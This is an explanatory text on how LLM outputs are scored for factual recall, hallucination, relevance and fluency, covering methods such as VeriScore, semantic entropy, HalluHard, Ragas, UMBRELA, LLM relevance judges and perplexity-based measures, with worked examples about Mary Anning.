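An answer can have perfect precision and still tell the reader very little. "Mary Anning was a fossil collector" scores 100%, more than the longer answer above. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues note that it is far easier for a model to state one correct fact than to state 50 without a mistake, yet both answers have perfect precision.

The usual remedy is to report recall too, which is the share of the expected facts that the answer includes. Recall is easy to measure when a question has one short answer, but harder for a question like "Who was Mary Anning?" because nobody has a complete list of the expected facts, and two biographers would draw up different lists.

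SAFE and VeriScore get round this by fixing a number of facts, $K$, and treating it as the full amount:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{F}{K}, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot P \cdot R_K}{P + R_K}$$

Here $P$ is the factual precision, and the second formula combines precision and recall into one number that is high only if both are high. For each dataset, VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in the models' answers. If $K$ is 10, the Anning answer with 3 supported claims out of 4 has a recall of 0.30 and a combined score of 0.43.

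Both methods cap recall at 1 because $F/K$ exceeds 1 whenever an answer has more than $K$ supported claims. Without the cap, if $K = 10$, an answer with 30 supported claims and no errors would have a recall of 3 and a combined score of 1.5. The cap also means that supported claims beyond the first $K$ add nothing to recall.

The choice of $K$ is a more serious problem. $K$ reflects how much models tend to write, and a question may need far more or far less. "When was Mary Anning born?" needs one fact. In a dataset where $K$ is 10, the perfect answer "1799" has a recall of 0.1 and a combined score of 0.18. An answer that gave the year and then digressed about Dorset, making 20 claims in all, 12 of them supported, would have a precision of only 60%, but its recall would be 1 and its combined score 0.75. The worse answer would then score much higher. Taking $K$ from the models' own answers is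 also somewhat circular, since adding a few long-winded models to the comparison would raise $K$ and lower the other models' recall.

One alternative is to have experts list the facts that each answer must contain. Fan and colleagues mention KnowMT-Bench, a benchmark that checks answers against such "must-have" facts. This measures recall properly, but only for questions that have such a list. An easier option is to report $F$ and precision separately. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measure detail by the number of correct claims rather than the length of the answer, because a model can make an answer longer by adding false claims.

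### What it costs to check claims

Looking up every claim takes a lot of work. The answers that Fan and colleagues used to test their checker contained about 12 claims each. At five searches per claim, one answer needs about 60 searches, and a model has to write each query and read the results.

The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer because it does most of these steps one after another. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues wanted to use it as a training reward, which requires thousands of verdicts in quick succession. They sent all the sentences of an answer to the model that extracts claims at once, ran the web searches in parallel, and had many copies of a model check the claims simultaneously. This cut the average time to less than five seconds. The total computation is about the same, so the speedup depends on having enough hardware to run it in parallel.

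Chen, Asai and colleagues reduced the computation by scoring the whole answer at once instead of splitting it. For their training reward, a model compares the answer with the retrieved documents and looks for contradictions. This method processes two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time. They also download up to ten web pages per question before training starts, so training needs no live search. The contradiction check catches only claims that the documents contradict. If the answer said that Anning was fond of chess and none of the documents mentioned chess, the check would let the claim through, while VeriScore would count it as unsupported.

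Human checking is slower still. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students took around 10 hours to annotate just over 120 claims about research papers because they had to understand the papers first.

### Scoring by disagreement

Without evidence, a scorer has to rely on the tendency of guesses to vary from one attempt to the next. SelfCheckGPT (2023) applies this idea to each sentence of an answer. The program generates $N$ further answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and compares the sentence with each of them. One version uses an entailment model for the comparison:

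$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{answer } n \text{ contradicts } s)$$

Suppose the sentence is "She died in London in 1847", and of five new answers one says London, two say Lyme Regis, one says Bath and one says Bristol. If the entailment model gives a contradiction probability of 1 to the four answers that disagree and 0 to the one that agrees, the average is 0.8, which marks the sentence as a probable hallucination. The sentence about her birth might score close to 0. Another version uses a language model to classify whether each new answer supports the sentence.

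Semantic entropy, also from 2023, measures how widely the answers to a question spread over different meanings. The program samples perhaps ten answers and sorts them into clusters. Two answers belong in the same cluster if an entailment model finds that each implies the other, so "Lyme Regis" and "She died in Lyme Regis" go together. "Somewhere in England" goes in a cluster of its own, because Lyme Regis implies England but England doesn't imply Lyme Regis. The score is then

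$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x) \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ a cluster and $s$ a sampled answer. The probability of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities that the model gives to the answers in it, scaled so that all the clusters add up to 1. If the model's owner doesn't disclose the probabilities, the share of samples in each cluster can stand in for them.

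The clustering is what distinguishes this from ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate outcome. Ten equally likely wordings of "Lyme Regis" have an ordinary entropy of $\log 10$, about 2.3, and a semantic entropy of 0. Here are three invented models that each answer "Where did Mary Anning die?" ten times:

| Model | Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lyme Regis 10 times | 0 |
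| B | Lyme Regis 5 times, London 3 times, Bristol twice | 1.03 |
| C | London 10 times | 0 |

For a long answer, the method splits the text into claims, has a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computes the entropy of new answers to those questions. It needs no search engine but several generations per claim, so it doesn't necessarily use fewer resources than looking the claims up.

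Model C is wrong every time but gets the same perfect score as model A under both methods, because neither formula depends on where Anning died. This happens whenever a model has learned something false, for example from a popular misconception in its training data. In the letter-counting test by Kalai and colleagues, the model gave only two different answers, both wrong, so its semantic entropy based on counts can't have been above $\log 2$, or 0.69. That is lower than the score of model B, whose most frequent answer is correct.

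Disagreement can also cause correct answers to be scored as hallucinations. "Name a fossil that Mary Anning found" has several right answers, and a model that can produce them all will give different ones. The scores are therefore better understood as measures of the model's uncertainty, which often accompanies error on questions with a single right answer.

Long conversations are also harder to score because a model that has made a mistake tends to build on it. In *HalluHard*, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the same conversation. A scorer that sampled ten new versions of the third reply would generate each one from a history that already contained the mistake, so the samples might well agree on it.

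### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of the questions correctly, and about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong. HalluHard has 950 opening questions that call for long answers: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so every conversation has three turns. The scoring depends on the sources the tested model cites for its claims, except in programming, where citations are uncommon.

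The checker tests whether each claim's cited source exists and supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination, so a true claim with the wrong citation fails. This standard lies between faithfulness and factuality because the claim must agree with a source, but the model chooses that source. One example in the paper is a statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation correctly points to the SimpleQA paper, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

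The checker works like SAFE with two changes. It opens the cited pages and PDF files in full, whereas SAFE uses only snippets, and it stops searching once a model judges the evidence sufficient or after five rounds. It then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and a model judges the claim. Claims that remain undecided go to a more expensive model that can search the web by itself.

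On the claims that the two students annotated, the new checker agreed with their joint verdict on content 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The two students agreed with each other on 92.5%. The checker cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. The sample was small, though, and the checker's lead of three percentage points over that model is about four claims.

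For the three subjects with citations, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. The checker samples five claims from each reply, which Fan and colleagues say makes models with long and short answers comparable. This equalises the amount of checking, but a model that made only a few safe claims would still score well, so the sampling doesn't replace measuring recall. The rate also misses false claims without citations, because the extractor takes only claims that have one. In programming, the rate is the share of replies that contain at least one invented package, import or function call. The published average combines these per-claim and per-reply rates.

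The February 2026 paper tested models that newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had an average hallucination rate of 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 had 60.0%, and GPT-5-nano, the smallest model, had 85.1%. These rates are far higher than those on LongFact, partly because the questions are about obscure details and partly because a claim can count as hallucinated because of its citation.

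Hallucination rates tended to rise over the three turns in the subjects with citations. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models conditioning on their earlier mistakes, and the repeated references support that explanation. The follow-up questions may also have become harder, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two effects. In programming the rate fell, probably because the conversations moved from broad requests to small fixes.

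The evidence on whether reasoning reduces hallucination is mixed. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning and between 25.7% and 33.5% with it, although more reasoning didn't always help. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about the same rate with and without reasoning across the benchmark. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found higher rates in two older reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, their rates were 10 and 13 points higher than those of their counterparts without reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models' training on mathematics and code didn't put enough emphasis on factuality.

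### Does web search solve the problem?

On SimpleQA, web search almost does. Fan and colleagues dispute that this holds in general, since the best model they tested still failed on about 30% of claims with search switched on. Their own results are more favourable to search than that suggests. These are the hallucination rates without and with it:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming |
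|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% |

Search lowered the rate in six of the eight comparisons, often by a large amount. The two increases, of 2.1 and 3.3 points, are small enough to be chance, because each legal figure is based on at most 1,500 claims and each programming figure on 600 replies.

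Search helps most with invented sources. On the research questions, it reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. It was less effective at preventing the models from misreporting real sources. The published rates imply that, among claims with a sound reference, search reduced misreporting from about 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from about 74% to 24% for Opus.

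The difference between the two models may have more to do with what they cite than with how carefully they read. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. Many of these are available mainly as PDFs that the models couldn't open from a search result, so GPT-5.2 was probably describing them from their abstracts. Opus cited more encyclopaedia pages, which it could read in full. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate on this benchmark by choosing sources that are easier to read, even when a specialist would prefer the original paper.

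## How is relevance scored?

An answer can have a factual precision of 100% and still miss the question. Suppose somebody asks "What did Mary Anning discover?" and a chatbot replies:

Fossil collectors search cliffs and beaches for the remains of extinct animals. Storms help them by exposing fresh rock. Geologists have learned about ancient life from their finds.

All of this is true, so a claim checker would find no errors, but it describes Anning's profession instead of her discoveries. Detecting this problem requires a relevance score. Scoring methods differ depending on whether relevance means addressing a question or selecting the important content of a source.

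### Relevance to a question

The simplest method compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $u$ is the embedding of the question and $v$ that of the answer, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Identical texts score 1, and unrelated ones score much lower. But a good answer doesn't have to resemble the question, and a chatbot that answered "What did Mary Anning discover?" by repeating the question would get a perfect score.

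Es and colleagues avoid this by comparing the user's question with questions that a language model writes from the answer alone. The score in their toolkit, Ragas, is the average similarity:

$$\text{answer relevancy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(E_{g_i}, E_o)$$

Here $E_o$ is the embedding of the user's question, $E_{g_i}$ is the embedding of the $i$-th generated question, and $N$ is 3 by default. The Ragas documentation page *Response Relevancy* gives the example "Where is France and what is its capital?" The answer "France is in western Europe" leads only to questions about location, so it gets a lower score for being incomplete. Even a direct answer may score below 1, as when a correct reply to "When was the first super bowl?" scores 0.917 in another example on the page. A reply with the wrong date would probably score about the same, because it would lead to the same questions.

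Es and colleagues tested the method in 2023 by having ChatGPT write a normal answer and a deliberately incomplete one to each of 50 questions. The reverse-question method matched the human annotators' preference 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Having ChatGPT grade each answer from 0 to 10 matched their preference 52% of the time, and having it choose between the two answers matched it 40% of the time. ChatGPT was a weak judge by current standards, so we can't infer much from these results about today's LLM judges. The test also didn't include answers about the wrong subject.

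*ARES* (2023) introduced a classifier trained to score answer relevance, which was on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than Ragas. If all the irrelevant training examples are about unrelated subjects, such a classifier may learn only to recognise a shared topic, and it would then accept the reply about fossil collectors.

An LLM judge instead needs a description of the grades. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source version of the relevance judge that Microsoft developed for its search engine, Bing. It grades passages of text, though the scale would suit answers too:

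| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | has nothing to do with the query |
| 1 | seems related but contains no part of an answer |
| 2 | contains at least part of an answer, but unclearly or among other material |
| 3 | is dedicated to the query and contains at least part of an answer |

The difference between grades 0 and 1 is useful because it separates sharing a topic from answering a question. However, the prompt also includes an instruction to consider how trustworthy the passage is, so a suspected error may lower the relevance grade.

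A judge can also compare a model's answer with one from a reference model and choose the more relevant. The model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Choosing between two answers is often easier than grading one, but the result depends on the reference model's answer. The reply about fossil collectors would lose to an answer that named a plesiosaur. It might beat an answer about the history of Dorset, although neither of these addresses the question.

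### Relevance as the selection of important content

For summaries, the traditional score is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a summary that a person wrote. The version called ROUGE-1 counts single words:

$$\text{ROUGE-1 recall} = \frac{\text{reference words that also appear in the summary}}{\text{all words in the reference}}$$

The idea is that the person has already selected the important content, so a summary that shares many of the words has probably selected it too. This makes the score depend heavily on who wrote the reference. Take the summary "Mill Bridge will close for six weeks", based on the council notice used earlier, and two equally reasonable references:

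| Reference | Shared words | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Bridge will close on 3 March for six weeks | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
| The council will spend £400,000 on repairs to Mill Bridge | 3 of 10 | 0.30 |

A paraphrase of either reference could score close to 0.

References can also be faulty. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, examined a popular collection of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. About 4% of the reference summaries in its test set had flaws such as leftover web code or links to other stories. One summary of a football article included a headline about the team's Christmas party, so a system could have scored higher by mentioning the party. The researchers also found that nearly 60% of what readers considered important was in the first third of an article. The best systems of the time scored only slightly higher than a program that copied the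 first three sentences, so a good ROUGE score on news was weak evidence that a system could identify important content.

An LLM judge doesn't need a reference summary, but the wording of the grades can change what the judge measures. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tried three kinds of prompt in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*. In the first, the judge gives a reason and then a grade from 1 to 5. In the second, it chooses from five descriptions, one for each grade. In the third, it compares two summaries twice, with their order swapped the second time. All three prompts define relevance as selecting important content, but the second prompt's description of the top grade requires only that everything in the summary be relevant to the article. The summary "Buses will run along Station Road" meets that description even though it leaves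 out the closure of the bridge.

A more explicit approach is to list the key facts and count how many the output contains. If $c_k$ is 1 when the output contains fact $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the importance of the fact, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of search system tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses such lists for long answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models split each request into at most ten subtopics and label each one "vital" or "okay" before people correct the list. For example, a request about the impact of sport on society became nine subtopics, including athletes' pay and new equipment. The organisers then extract key facts, called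 nuggets, from the relevant documents and match them to the subtopics. Scoring coverage alone would reward an answer for including as much as possible, but TREC limits answers to 400 words.

### One evasive answer, scored five ways

The table compares the reply about fossil collectors with the same reply with "Mary Anning was a fossil collector" added at the start, and with "A plesiosaur", which is correct but brief. The reference answer for ROUGE is "Mary Anning discovered the first complete skeleton of a plesiosaur". The key facts are her ichthyosaur and plesiosaur, weighted 1 each, and her pterosaur, weighted 0.5. The figures in the first two rows are invented but plausible, and the last row gives the grades the answers should get under the UMBRELA scale.

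| Method | Evasive reply | With her name added | "A plesiosaur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Reverse question | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Key facts | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| LLM judge, 0 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first three methods fail. For the evasive reply, a model would write questions like "How do fossil collectors find fossils?", which aren't very similar to the original, so the score is fairly low, as it should be. But if the reply mentions Anning, the model may write "Who was Mary Anning?", which is much more similar, and the score rises although the reply still doesn't answer the question. "A plesiosaur" scores poorly because nobody could guess the question from it. ROUGE gives "A plesiosaur" the same score as the evasive reply, which matches the reference only on "the" and "of".

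Checking for key facts and using an LLM judge both rank the answers correctly. For the first method, someone has to list the key facts. The second works only if the prompt distinguishes responses that are related to the question from responses that answer it, and the judge applies that distinction correctly, which judges don't always do.

### Disagreement, length and refusals

People often disagree about what is important in a text. Kryściński and colleagues had five people summarise each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. On average, an article had 16.6 sentences, of which at least one person chose 5.4, but three or more people agreed on only 0.6. When the summaries had to answer three given questions, three or more people agreed on 1.4 sentences. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because the task was vague, which is a good reason to decide on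 the key facts before scoring.

Experts also disagree about relevance. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) calculated how well the three experts in *SummEval* agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for relevance, at 0.41, compared with 0.80 for factual consistency with the article. Scores from Google's Gemini under four different prompts agreed much more closely, at 0.78. That may only mean that Gemini's scores reflect a single standard for what matters, while each expert applied their own.

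Relevance scores also tend to favour long texts, partly by design. In TREC 2025, a passage that covers one subtopic gets a grade of 2 out of 4, and only one that covers at least four gets a 4. Longer passages have more room to cover four subtopics, though the automatic judge is instructed to lower the grade for irrelevant extra material. Some of the preference is unintended. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that judges' grades are sensitive to a passage's length and to the words it shares with the query. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from a company that makes evaluation software, warns that judges tend to prefer long, confident answers.

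A justified refusal can score low on relevance. Suppose somebody asks what Anning ate on the morning she found the plesiosaur, and the model correctly answers that nobody knows. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* documents a reimplementation of the Ragas metric in which a model writes questions based on the answer. The score is 0 if the model flags the answer as noncommittal every time it writes a question. A made-up answer such as "She ate porridge" would score well, because the questions written from it would resemble the original. Langfuse's sample prompt for an LLM judge also counts a refusal as not relevant, even when refusing was appropriate. One solution is to score refusals separately. In *RefusalBench* (2025), a judge first decides whether a response is an answer or a refusal. Answers to answerable questions get a quality grade, and refusals of unanswerable questions earn credit if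 they give the right kind of reason.

### Can language models replace human relevance assessors?

Much of the evidence on relevance judges comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Assessors in this field grade the passages each system finds, and researchers use the grades to rank the systems. Human grading is slow and expensive. Microsoft has used language models alongside expert human assessors for most of Bing's offline measurements since late 2022.

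In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) ranked 77 entries to TREC 2024 using UMBRELA's judgments and compared the result with a ranking based on NIST assessors' judgments. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Tau is the share of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the share ordered oppositely, so the rankings disagreed on about one pair in 18. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for ranking systems in such evaluations, and found no obvious benefit from having people filter or correct its work. However, the average tau for a single topic was only 0.55, so the close agreement depends on averaging over many topics.

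UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. For example, it rated a page about recycling batteries and light bulbs perfectly relevant to a question about disposing of electronic devices, but the assessor rejected the page. The assessors also made mistakes, such as giving the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage for a question about cancer rates on "the east coast". Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues didn't have a second person grade the same topics, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would also occur between two human assessors.

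Clarke and Dietz (2024) objected in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* that a developer can build the judge into the system it will later grade. One TREC 2024 entry did this on purpose. The team pooled passages from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked them by grade. The entry came fifth based on UMBRELA's grades and 28th based on the human assessors' grades.

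Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everybody did something similar. They used UMBRELA's grades to reorder the results of every system, and then scored the systems with the same grades. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while the human grades gave them between 0.68 and 0.72. The agreement between the two rankings also fell:

| Systems compared | Tau, original results | Tau, results reordered by UMBRELA |
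|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The inflated scores are the strongest evidence. The lower tau is harder to interpret, because reordering every system's results with the same judge makes the systems more alike, and any two assessors will agree less about systems that are nearly equal. The same applies to the drop from 0.84 to 0.51 in the original results. People had also graded only 27 topics. Even so, researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and UMBRELA and the assessors agreed least on those comparisons.

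*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) is a reply from a group that included Clarke and Nick Craswell, one of the researchers behind the TREC study. The group points out that reordering results with UMBRELA also improved them according to the human assessors. Developers therefore have good reason to use a judge inside a search system, provided a different judge does the grading. The group recommends checking results against human grades and reserving one family of models for evaluation. A more robust option is a majority vote of several judges, excluding any related to the system under test.

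Later evidence supports the warning about related judges. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight models that reorder search results to judge one another. Each tended to give the highest scores to itself and to other models in its family. The 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each ranked itself first and the other second. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the related concern that a judge may unfairly penalise new methods whose results don't fit its own standard of relevance.

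Human grades can also disadvantage new systems. Assessors grade only passages that earlier systems ranked highly, and an ungraded passage normally counts as irrelevant. On the 2021 data, people had graded only 71% of the top ten results from one reasoning model that Meng and colleagues tested, compared with 97% for the smaller RankLLaMA. The reasoning model's low score may therefore partly reflect missing grades. This is a reason to use LLM judges to fill the gaps, even where people provide the main grades.

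Agreement on individual passages is still modest. The best automatic judges at TREC 2025 reached 0.30 to 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether that matters depends on how researchers use the grades. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, found that LLM judges were too generous. Their grades were still adequate for ranking systems on measures that depend on how high the relevant documents appear, but not on measures that count the relevant documents in the top ten. This is probably because generous grading distorts the count more than the order.

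*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) aims to let the model grade the passages it is confident about and leave the rest to people. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that LLM judges often give passages too high a grade and are highly confident in it, so many of these mistakes would never reach a person. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) instead trains a small classifier for each topic on human grades for that topic. This keeps a person's idea of relevance as the standard, but someone has to grade some passages for every new topic.

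## How is fluency scored?

The garbled answer about the Moon ("Because Moon it turn one time on axis...") is true and relevant, so only its fluency score would be low. The traditional way to score fluency is to measure how predictable the text is to a language model. The newer way is to ask an LLM judge to grade it.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $m$ tokens, perplexity is

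$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The bridge is closed" these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| bridge | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| closed | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The negative logs average 2.30, and the exponential of that is 10. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely tokens. A lower value means more predictable text, which researchers often take to mean more fluent text.

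Perplexity was first used to test models. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023) describes how chatbot developers measured it on conversations between people. An early GPT chatbot scored 16.28 on such a test, compared with 29.01 for an older type of model. A model that predicts human writing well has learned something about how people write. A fluency score instead uses one fixed model to score the texts that other models write, which is a weaker test because dull or repetitive text can also be easy to predict.

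### Where perplexity goes wrong

Repetition lowers perplexity because a model soon learns to expect more of it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and spoiled them by repeating the last few tokens. They scored the results with GPT-2, a model from 2019:

| Last five tokens | Average perplexity | Passages that scored better than the original |
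|---|---|---|
| not repeated | 412 | |
| repeated once | 50 | 61% |
| repeated 3 times | 22 | 99% |
| repeated 12 times | 8 | 100% |

A few passages with extremely high perplexity inflate the first average, so the last column is better evidence. After three repeats, nearly every passage scored better than its undamaged version.

Rare words raise perplexity. If the model gives "viaduct" a probability of 0.0001 where it gave "bridge" 0.01, "The viaduct is closed" has a perplexity of 32, while the equally fluent "The bridge is closed" has a perplexity of 10.

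Perplexity also tends to fall as a text gets longer, even though the formula averages over tokens, because the extra context makes later tokens easier to predict. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77 and 188 separately but 61 together, which implies that the second had a perplexity of only about 40 when it followed the first. Even context that makes no sense can lower the score. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports that putting a long string of nonsense words before a Chinese sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

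Small changes in punctuation also affect perplexity. Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average in Wang and colleagues' data from 169 to 280. Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it, so a score of 20 from GPT-2 doesn't mean the same as a score of 20 from a newer model.

### Subtracting word frequency

The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, corrects for rare words. It compares the probability of a sentence $S$ under the language model, $p_M(S)$, with the probability $p_u(S)$ that one gets by multiplying the overall frequencies of its words:

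$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)\right)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of tokens, and a higher score is better. Suppose the word frequencies are 5% for "the", 0.01% for "bridge", 1% for "is" and 0.02% for "closed", and that "viaduct" is a hundred times rarer than "bridge". With invented model probabilities for the scrambled sentence, the scores are:

| Sentence | Perplexity | SLOR |
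|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed | 10 | 4.0 |
| The viaduct is closed | 32 | 4.0 |
| Closed bridge the is | 316 | 0.6 |

The score no longer penalizes "viaduct", because the word is rare in general, not just in this sentence. The scrambled sentence still scores badly because its words, though common enough, are in an unlikely order.

Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, tested SLOR on 2,955 sentences that four programs had shortened and people had rated for fluency from 1 to 3. The correlation with these ratings was 0.45 for SLOR and 0.33 for perplexity. ROUGE-L reached 0.43, but it needed three to five human-written references per sentence. Taking the logarithm of perplexity, which keeps the same information, raised its correlation to 0.40, probably because a few huge values distort the raw figures. The remaining gain of about 0.05 comes from subtracting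 word frequency. None of the correlations is high, but the raters themselves agreed only modestly, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

SLOR is still in use. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) includes it among measures of how easily people read a text. However, SLOR makes the problem with repetition worse. If a model repeats "viaduct" until the next "viaduct" has a probability of 0.9, each repeat adds about 13.7 to the sum, while a typical token in the example adds 4.

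### Acceptability classifiers and repetition counts

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise acceptable sentences. One common training set, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, has about 10,000 sentences from linguistics publications, whose authors marked each sentence as acceptable or not. The classifier returns the probability that a new sentence is acceptable, and the score of a longer text is usually the average over its sentences.

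Acceptability is not quite the same as grammaticality. Kann and colleagues cite Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but which many people would reject, and point out that people accept ungrammatical sentences in poems and casual speech. Linguists also disagree about whether acceptability is binary or a matter of degree. A more practical problem for scoring model outputs is that an acceptability classifier scores each sentence separately, so if a model writes the same good sentence ten times, all ten pass.

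Counting repetition catches this. The distinct-bigram share is the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number. "The bridge is closed the bridge is closed" has seven two-word sequences, four of them different, so its share is 0.57. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports the share of repeated four-word sequences and a measure of vocabulary diversity alongside perplexity. When the vocabulary is too narrow, the paper crosses out the perplexity in its tables and doesn't count it as a best result.

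Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, combine perplexity and repetition in one number, the fluency-diversity rate:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{(\text{distinct-bigram share})^2}{\ln(\text{PPL})}$$

Squaring the distinct-bigram share is necessary to penalize repetition. If a model wrote a whole text twice and the second copy were perfectly predictable, the share and the log of perplexity would both roughly halve. Their plain ratio would stay about the same, but the ratio with the share squared would fall by about half.

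Cedro and Martens scored different explanations of why a program had rated somebody a good credit risk. One was a list that kept repeating "The second most important feature is..." with a new number each time, and another explained the decision in connected prose. They also wrote a deliberately empty text, with sentences such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction". They don't give its fluency-diversity rate, but it follows from their other figures:

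| Text | Distinct-bigram share | Perplexity | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive list | 0.62 | 4.65 | 0.25 |
| Connected prose | 0.92 | 15.10 | 0.31 |
| Empty text | 0.94 | 17.37 | 0.31 |

Perplexity alone would have ranked the list first by a wide margin. The combined score corrects this, but it can't distinguish the prose from the empty text. That is acceptable in a fluency score, since sentences without substance can still be well written, but the score doesn't measure overall quality.

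Other researchers have looked for a replacement among the numbers a model computes internally while reading a text. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such measures and found that several mainly reflected the length of the text. After correction for length, two measures tracked variety of vocabulary, and none worked as a general measure of quality.

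### LLM judges of fluency

The instruction to an LLM judge is usually short, along these lines:

> Rate the fluency of the answer from 1 (choppy, awkward or hard to understand) to 5 (smooth and natural). Ignore whether it is true or relevant. Reply with the number only.

The prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) is similar but runs from 0 to 5. It leaves out the user's question, so the judge has less opportunity to let relevance affect the grade. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example for each grade from 0 to 4. "Tree happy run sky computer always" gets 0, and "The results was showing that experiment succeed good" gets 2. The top two examples are both free of errors:

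- Grade 3: "The experiment demonstrated positive results, showing success in the implementation."
- Grade 4: "The experiment yielded promising results, confirming the effectiveness of our approach."

They differ in style, and reasonable editors might disagree about which is better. On a scale like this, a judge's stylistic preferences largely determine how it ranks good writers.

Judges can compare texts for fluency, as they can for relevance. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) prompts the judge for a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or equally good. Comparison can reveal differences too small to change a grade, provided the prompt allows ties. Without ties, the judge has to choose between two equally fluent texts on some basis other than fluency.

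Some developers combine a judge with older tools. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026), which describes small models that write stories in Romanian, has Gemini 2.5 Flash grade fluency from 0 to 100 and list grammatical errors. It also runs LanguageTool, a grammar checker based on fixed rules, because judges tend to favour text that resembles their own.

### Does fluency still separate strong models in English?

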